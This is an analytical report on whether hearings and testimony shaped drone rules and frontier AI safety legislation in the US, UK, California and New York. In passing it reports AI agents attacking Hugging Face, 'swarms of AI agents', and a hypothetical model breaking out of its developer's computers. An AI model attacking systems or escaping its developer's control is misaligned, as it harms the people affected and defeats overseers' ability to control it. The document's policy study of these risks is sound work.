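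Later research supported Canoll's concern about drones' hard parts. In 2017 a university group working for the FAA found that a drone can damage an airliner's structure more than a bird of the same weight at the same speed. That year British tests for the government and the pilots' union found some helicopter windscreens especially vulnerable. Manufacturers objected that some of the test objects were assembled from parts, not complete drones.

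In 2018 the University of Dayton Research Institute fired a DJI Phantom drone at the wing of a small plane at 238 miles per hour, and the drone tore into the wing. DJI demanded that the institute withdraw its video, arguing that the impact was faster than a real collision would be. Speed matters because an object that hits twice as fast has four times the energy. But even a realistic test shows only what happens when a drone hits an aircraft, not how often that will happen.

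### Two British inquiries

In March 2015 the House of Lords European Union Committee reported on the civilian drone industry's growth and risks. It repeated an estimate that drones could create 150,000 jobs across the EU by 2050. The peers wanted commercial operators to register their drones first, and hobbyists later. They also supported geofencing, software that keeps drones out of restricted areas.

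The government consulted on registration from December 2016, legislated for it in 2018 and started the scheme in November 2019. The peers had already proposed registration, but they were not the only likely influence. The United States had required it since December 2015, and EU officials were preparing similar rules.

In December 2018 reports of drones closed Gatwick, Britain's second-busiest airport, for more than a day and disrupted about 1,000 flights. Police never identified a drone or its operator. The closure showed that reported sightings alone can cause great disruption, even if some are mistaken.

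The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee then held an inquiry and reported in October 2019. It heard conflicting accounts of the number of near misses and found no agreement on what would happen if a drone hit an airliner. The MPs asked the government to assess the risk properly and publish the results by the end of 2020. This was sensible, since reports had already risen sharply and no one had established what they meant.

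Ministers responded to the closure of Gatwick before the committee did. In January 2019 they announced new police powers over drones, and in March they enlarged the no-fly zones around airports. Parliament passed the police powers in 2021. The timing suggests that the closure and earlier government consultations were the main causes of these measures, although the inquiry may have kept ministers under pressure to act.

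### Three American rules and their sources

The American exemption for hobbyists came from section 336 of a 2012 aviation law, which barred the FAA from making new rules for model aircraft that hobbyists flew under a community organisation's safety guidelines. Michael Whitaker, the FAA's deputy head, told the House in 2015 that the law prevented the agency from regulating recreational drones. When the FAA made hobbyists register anyway, one of them sued, and in May 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had broken the law. Congress restored registration that December and repealed section 336 in October 2018.

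The table applies the four tests of influence to the repeal and to the two rules on remote identification and flights beyond sight.

| Test | Repeal of the hobbyist exemption, 2018 | Remote identification, 2021 | Flights beyond sight, proposed 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Canoll asked for regulation in October 2015, but Larsen had already suggested revisiting the exemption | Whitaker raised radio tracking in October 2015; Congress ordered work on standards in July 2016 | Misener asked for a proposal in March 2015, when an FAA advisory group was already studying such flights |
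| Specificity | Canoll suggested an online test for hobbyists; the law requires a test they can take electronically | Whitaker mentioned a radio signal but no detailed design | Misener wanted flexible rules based on risk, a common request |
| Credit | The law credits no witness | The FAA cited written comments when it changed the rule | Congress ordered the rule in 2024 |
| Rival explanations | The court ruling, reports of near misses and lobbying by pilots and drone companies | Demands from police and security agencies | Years of industry lobbying and a presidential order in June 2025 |

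Of the witnesses, Canoll has the strongest claim to have influenced the law. He asked Congress to direct the FAA to regulate recreational drones, and three years later Congress gave the agency power to do so. The "little test" he suggested also closely matches the law. But Larsen mentioned section 336 before any witness spoke, and the pilots' union could also make its case in private. Testimony probably helped build support for a change that some members already wanted, and the court ruling made the problem harder to ignore.

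Remote identification began as a response to the difficulty of finding a drone's operator. Whitaker told the House that the FAA struggled to enforce its rules because pilots could report where a drone was but not where its operator was. Peter DeFazio, an Oregon Democrat, said police in his home town could not trace the owner of a drone used to look through people's windows. Registration is little help in such cases because the number is on the drone, which may not be recovered. Congress ordered the work on standards nine months later, so the hearing could have contributed, but police and regulators would have needed a solution even without it.

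Written comments had a clearer effect on that rule. In 2019 the FAA proposed that most drones send their details over the internet as well as by radio. After receiving more than 50,000 comments, it dropped the internet requirement and explained why in the final rule of January 2021.

Amazon waited much longer for rules on flights beyond the operator's sight. The FAA published its proposal, known as Part 108, on August 7, 2025, more than ten years after Misener's complaint. Operators currently need individual permission for such flights. A 2024 law gave the agency until December 7, 2026 to issue the final rule, but the White House's regulatory review office had held it since July 10, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The rule was still under review on the morning of December 8, after the deadline had passed, according to *FAA Misses Congressional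 Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

The main safety dispute is over who must give way. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would sometimes have to yield to a drone, but not near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association wants drones to be able to detect and avoid every aircraft, whatever equipment it carries. In 2015 Gilligan had cited the same unsolved problem as a reason for delay, and Canoll had asked for drones with active collision-avoidance technology.

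The right-of-way change is distinctive enough to trace. An FAA advisory committee on drone flights beyond the operator's sight recommended something similar in March 2022, so its members are a much more likely source than anyone who testified in 2015. The FAA reopened public comment on the issue in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance, Ryan reported. If the rule changes again, the pilots' written objections will probably deserve more credit than any hearing.

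The privacy campaigners got less from Congress. The 2018 law declared that people should operate drones in a way that respects privacy, but it did not include the warrant requirement for police that Stepanovich had asked for five years earlier.

### Human control of armed systems

Weapons came up only briefly at the 2013 hearing. Leahy asked Miller whether police should ever arm a drone with lethal weapons, and Miller answered, "Absolutely not." In Britain, the House of Lords set up a committee in January 2023 to examine AI in weapon systems, including armed drones. The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, that December.

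The Ministry of Defence told the peers that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. Defence officials and officers supported "context-appropriate human involvement", meaning that the amount of human control can vary with the weapon and situation. For example, a missile-defence system may have seconds to react, while a drone crew following a vehicle may have hours.

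Academic and legal witnesses worried more about whether that human involvement would be meaningful. A person who approves a target has little control if they lack the time or information to question the computer's choice. People may also trust the machine too readily. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted a ban on autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and on those designed to target people.

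The committee asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, ensure human control throughout a weapon's life and lead international efforts to regulate such weapons. It also wanted a ban on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. In its February 2024 reply, the government repeated its commitment to human control of nuclear weapons. But it refused to adopt a definition, and maintained that existing humanitarian law was the right basis for regulating autonomous weapons. Without a definition, Parliament will find it hard to check the ministry's assurance that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons.

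## Whether testimony changed frontier AI law

By December 4, 2026, Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier AI, although its members had produced more than half a dozen bills, drafts and frameworks. California, New York and Illinois had each enacted such a law, according to the think tank AEI's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Of the proposals that witnesses made to Congress, licensing reappeared most clearly in lawmakers' own proposals. Two senators included it in a framework four months after Altman suggested it, but left it out of their later bill.

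### How licensing became a testing programme

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published their framework for an AI law on September 8, 2023. An independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test its models before release and report incidents.

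At the May 16 hearing where Altman testified, Hawley doubted that a new agency would work, because companies tend to capture their regulators. Three weeks later he published a list of principles that included licences for companies making generative AI. He apparently changed his mind, and the timing makes the hearing a plausible cause.

Similar proposals already existed. Microsoft had published a plan for licensing AI models in May 2023, and Lindsey Graham and Elizabeth Warren had introduced a bill in July to license the largest online platforms. The framework also covered risky uses, the focus of IBM's testimony. It credits no witness. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed licensing before the subcommittee on September 12, after the framework was published.

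Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, would not require developers to get a licence. The Energy Department would test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control, and developers would have to take part before deploying them. But the bill doesn't set a standard that models must meet. If the tests showed that a model could help someone attack a power grid, the department would report the result and advise Congress on permanent rules, whereas a licensing body could refuse permission to deploy the model.

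Altman had told senators four months earlier that prior approval would be "disastrous". His reversal may have made licensing harder to defend, but the change of government also did. In 2023 Democrats held the presidency and the subcommittee chair. By 2025 Republicans controlled Congress and the White House, and President Trump opposed restrictions on AI companies.

In September 2026 the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote. They wrote that attacks by swarms of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). They cited incidents rather than testimony as their reason. Hawley said the administration was already doing some testing informally and he wanted "a little more process around it" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). That was much less than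 the licence he supported in 2023.

### Evaluation, incident reports, liability and whistleblowers

The table applies the four tests to the other proposals, including the FRONTIER Act. This House bill, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is the broadest of the bipartisan measures.

| Proposal | Timing | Specificity | Credit | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Marcus and others asked for it in 2023; the FRONTIER Act followed in 2026 | Low, because many groups wanted outside audits | Obernolte cited catastrophic risk and clear rules for developers | State bills; campaigns by safety groups |
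| Incident reporting | In the senators' framework in 2023, three years before Kokotajlo asked for incident logs | Low | The framework names no witness | California's 2024 bill; reporting rules in other industries |
| Liability | Hawley raised it himself in May 2023 | His 2026 plan differs from Ohm's | Hawley compared AI with other products | Existing product liability law; harm to chatbot users |
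| Whistleblower protection | Saunders and Toner asked for it in September 2024; a Senate bill followed in May 2025 | Moderate | Its sponsor had already questioned OpenAI about staff agreements | An open letter from employees; California's 2024 bill |

At the first hearing, Senator Hawley asked Altman why Congress shouldn't simply let people sue AI companies. In June 2023, he and Blumenthal introduced a bill to deny AI companies the legal immunity that online platforms have for their users' posts. In September 2025, 13 days after bereaved parents told his subcommittee about their children's conversations with chatbots, he and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a bill that would treat AI systems as products under liability law. The parents' testimony may have affected when he acted and who joined him, but he had already wanted a right to sue for more than two years.

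Hawley's 2026 proposal would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that criminal hacking penalties apply to both, Roll Call reported. Ohm, who wanted strict liability instead, told senators that state injury law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could already support some claims. Courts may therefore hold a developer responsible without a new statute.

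It is less clear whether testimony led to the Senate whistleblower bill. In June 2024, Saunders and Kokotajlo signed a public letter asking AI companies not to retaliate against staff who raised concerns. That August, Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who later introduced the bill, wrote to OpenAI about agreements that might stop employees from reporting problems to the government. The hearing with former employees came six weeks after his letter. The former employees probably helped produce the bill, but their efforts began outside Congress.

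A bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, matches testimony more closely than any of these proposals. It would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Russell asked for a mandatory off switch in July 2023. But California legislators had already written a shutdown requirement into a bill in 2024, and the idea is much older than Russell's testimony.

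### The Senate talks of September 2026

Separately from Hawley and Blumenthal, Senate majority leader John Thune was working on a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go.

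The negotiators were considering a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were meeting it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) explained that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Unlike a licence, a duty of care lets a company release a model without prior approval, so officials would have to notice the danger and act in time.

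OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks. According to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026), Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were sceptical because they thought the result might let the industry police itself. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the negotiations and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard.

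The "Rogue AI" hearing of September 30 came too late to shape this draft. Thune and Klobuchar had built the draft on a bill they got through committee in the previous Congress. Reuters learned about the duty of care from a Senate aide and a lobbyist, so at least one lobbyist knew what the senators were discussing before they published any text.

On September 16, 20 organisations and five individuals sent their letter to Senate leaders. They addressed the complaint about self-policing by asking Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set safety standards. They called this and their other demands, on audits and state laws, the minimum they expected. The groups cited the summer's incidents and accounts from whistleblowers. ARI's copy shows that Kokotajlo, who testified two weeks later, was among the signatories. If a future bill contains these demands, the letter will explain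 their inclusion as well as his testimony would.

By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that any markup would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The same day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

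The table gives the latest dated step for each federal proposal, none of which had become law by December 4.

| Proposal | Main provisions | Latest dated step |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | Energy Department tests advanced models | Sponsors sought a vote on September 15, 2026; Blumenthal promoted it again on September 30 |
| FRONTIER Act | Published safety frameworks, independent audits, incident reports; overrides state laws on AI development for three years | Introduced July 23, 2026; lacked enough support for floor action on September 15 |
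| Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz draft | Duty of care; power to block models | Talks stalled by September 29, 2026, with no bill introduced |
| Warner's bill | AI risk management and security | Cruz blocked it on September 29, 2026 |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Kill switch; shutdown orders | Lieu sought support on September 15, 2026 |
| Hawley's liability bill | Liability for reckless design and deployment | Announced September 29, 2026 |
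| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators without licences; court order needed to block a model | Published by Politico on October 16, 2026; Anthropic promised changes within days |

Democrats released two other proposals on the same day: Cantwell's framework for catastrophic risks and a House Democrat's draft to make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

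Neither the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents nor the September hearing could have produced the FRONTIER Act's main structure, because Obernolte and Trahan had already released a draft in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors kept independent audits and incident reporting in the July bill, which they limited mainly to the largest developers.

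### A company's draft bill

Three people with knowledge of the effort told Politico that Anthropic's representatives had privately given lawmakers the text of a complete bill. No committee had discussed this text at a hearing. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

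Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue a blocking order, and the court would decide without deferring to the department or to the independent evaluators. Judges would have to weigh the harm that the order would do to the developer, its users and the public. A critic quoted in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) objected that the draft doesn't tell judges to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

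If an evaluator found on a Monday that a new model could break out of its developer's computers, the draft would give the evaluator until Thursday to warn the Commerce Department. The department would then have to prepare a case and win in court before it could stop the release, whereas a licensing body could withhold permission. The court procedure protects companies from arbitrary officials, which is a legitimate concern, but it is poorly suited to a danger that the draft requires to be imminent.

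Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the department but would not need a licence, and the department could never set standards for them. The developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to meet licensing standards. Hashim thought Anthropic's draft was better than that bill on security and on AI that automates its own development, but much weaker overall.

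Anthropic's draft also differs from the company's public testimony to Congress. In July 2023 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Judiciary subcommittee that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before release. The draft would allow a model that failed an evaluation to go on sale unless a court intervened.

The leak shows that a company can give legislators detailed legal language without a hearing, but it does not show that any legislator adopted that language. Its clearest effect so far was on Anthropic, which said after several days of criticism that it would rewrite its preemption wording because it was "not precise enough", according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). If a committee had held a hearing on the text, opposing witnesses could have raised the same objections months earlier.

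The draft's thresholds for damage and injury match the definition of catastrophic risk in California's law, which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* gives as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damages.

### California and New York

California's legislature passed its first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. Three campaign groups sponsored it, which in California means they helped develop it. When sponsors later testify for a bill, their testimony cannot be the source of provisions they had already helped write.

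A letter from Anthropic had a better-documented effect. The company asked for changes in July 2024, and in August the bill's author, Scott Wiener, dropped a planned state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Wiener said the amendments addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. The letter passes the tests of timing and credit, and the record of Congress on frontier AI has no comparable example.

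Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. He thought it too broad and not properly based on risk, according to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) by CCIA, a trade association. He then asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, outside evaluation, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. In July Wiener expanded a narrower bill, SB 53, to include much of what they recommended, and the bill's text credits the group's work.

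The experts' report is therefore the strongest case of expert advice influencing an American law on frontier AI. But SB 1047 included incident reporting and whistleblower protection before the group existed. The experts seem mainly to have made old proposals acceptable to a governor who had rejected them, rather than supplied new ones. They did this through a commissioned report, not through testimony limited by a senator's five minutes of questions.

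New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 |
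| Main sources | SB 1047 and the experts' report | The legislature's own bill, then SB 53 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Removed before the final version | Outside audits, which would have started in 2030 | The ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk; most of the maximum fine |

In both states, legislators kept the duties to publish a safety plan and report incidents, but removed duties that would have given outsiders more power over a model. Companies had lobbied against the stronger rules, and the New Republic describes SB 53 as the end of a years-long lobbying battle. Industry pressure could explain the changes, although California's governor had his own doubts about strict rules and could have vetoed a second bill.

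Much of SB 53 requires large companies to do what they already claimed to do, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. That made the law easier for them to accept, but it still matters because a company can abandon a voluntary promise more easily than a legal duty. Other states followed the same approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks that includes Illinois's law and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

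### What state AI committees wrote about

Many states have also set up committees to study AI. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares the risks in these committees' reports with those in research on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how computers affect them. The researchers searched all 50 states, found 31 committees, and analysed the reports that 18 of them had published.

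The researchers matched every explicit mention of a risk to one or more of 24 categories in the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks from 65 documents. They then compared the share of committee reports that mentioned each kind of risk with the share of documents that did. The shares were similar for misinformation (44 percent of reports and 46 percent of documents) and for discrimination and toxic content (61 and 70 percent).

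The 18 reports and the documents differed sharply on the dangers that Bengio, Russell and Kokotajlo described to Congress. None of the reports discussed AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, compared with 48 percent of the documents. In the study, the figures for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm are 13 percent of the reports and 57 percent of the documents. The 13 percent cannot be an exact share of 18 reports, since two would be 11 percent and three 17 percent, but the gap is too wide for this to matter.

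The committees also discussed benefits in more depth than risks. For each sector, the researchers gave each report up to two points for how fully it covered the benefits of AI and up to two for the risks. For government services, the reports earned 30 of 36 possible points on benefits and 21 on risks. Ten of the committees had been asked to consider how the state itself could use AI, which partly explains the gap.

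The comparison is biased towards finding a gap because researchers wrote the repository's documents to classify AI risks, whereas the committees had many other things to cover. The repository also draws on AI ethics and technology governance, so it doesn't represent human-computer interaction alone. One researcher did most of the matching.

The sample also omits the advice that mattered most for frontier AI. For California, it includes a 2023 report on generative AI rather than the 2025 expert report that informed SB 53. New York had no report to include. Illinois's task force did not discuss conflicting goals in its 2024 report, but the state later enacted a frontier AI law. Legislators in these states evidently got their concern about catastrophic risk from sources outside the sample.

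### Britain's missing bill

Committees in both Houses of the UK Parliament asked the government to do more about powerful models. In August 2023 the House of Commons committee on science and technology called for a focused AI bill in the next session. Ministers declined, preferring to let existing regulators apply general principles. In its final report of May 2024, the committee said the next government should be ready to legislate if that approach left gaps.

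The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee was more cautious about a broad new law, but in February 2024 it recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models. It thought the government would be naive to rely on voluntary commitments from a few companies. The government replied by defending its approach, in which developers agreed to let a public body, the AI Safety Institute, test their models.

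The general election of July 2024 changed policy more than either report did. Labour had promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the new government said in the King's Speech that it would seek to legislate. This resembles what the committees wanted, but the Lords report is an unlikely source. Labour's technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, said on February 4, 2024, two days after it was published, that the party would legally require companies to share test results. The Commons report came out almost four months after his statement.

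At the end of 2025, 17 months after the King's Speech, the government had not introduced its bill. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, had introduced his own bill to create an AI authority, but private members' bills rarely become law without government support. A written reply lets the public see that ministers accept a recommendation in principle, but it doesn't oblige them to find parliamentary time for a bill.

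### Incidents, lobbying and elections

Incidents explain the rush of activity in September 2026 better than testimony does. Hawley, Blumenthal and the coalition all cited incidents. Solender traced several new bipartisan efforts to the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned about the companies' products. Some of these employees' claims resembled Saunders's testimony to senators two years earlier, which few legislators acted on at the time.

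However, most of the proposals came before the incidents. Legislators had written testing, audits, incident reporting and kill switches into bills before July 2026. The attack on Hugging Face gave sponsors a new argument for these bills, and earlier testimony may have helped by giving them proposals ready to promote. That kind of influence is real but hard to credit to one witness.

Lobbying explains the changes to particular clauses better than testimony does, at least in California, where Wiener said whose concerns he had addressed. In Congress, OpenAI's dozens of meetings and Anthropic's draft show that companies had access, and the Senate's duty of care was closer to OpenAI's position than to the safety groups'. But that access did not produce a law. Many companies have wanted Congress to override state AI laws since at least 2025, and it probably would have done so by now if the industry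 controlled the outcome.

Elections and party politics best explain why nothing passed. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, and House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that ran past the November 3 election. He said companies could "self-regulate", while Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Two weeks before Hawley's witnesses testified, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the election as essentially gone.

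Political spending may also have made legislators cautious. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million. That November it chose its first target, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Hochul signed the weakened act a month later. The timing doesn't show that the fund changed her mind, but other legislators could see that they might face a well-funded campaign against them if they sponsored a strict AI law.

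Lieu has privately suggested that Democratic leaders create a bipartisan select committee on AI once they control the House. Such a committee could question witnesses about a published draft before settling the text. Congress has rarely done this with frontier AI.
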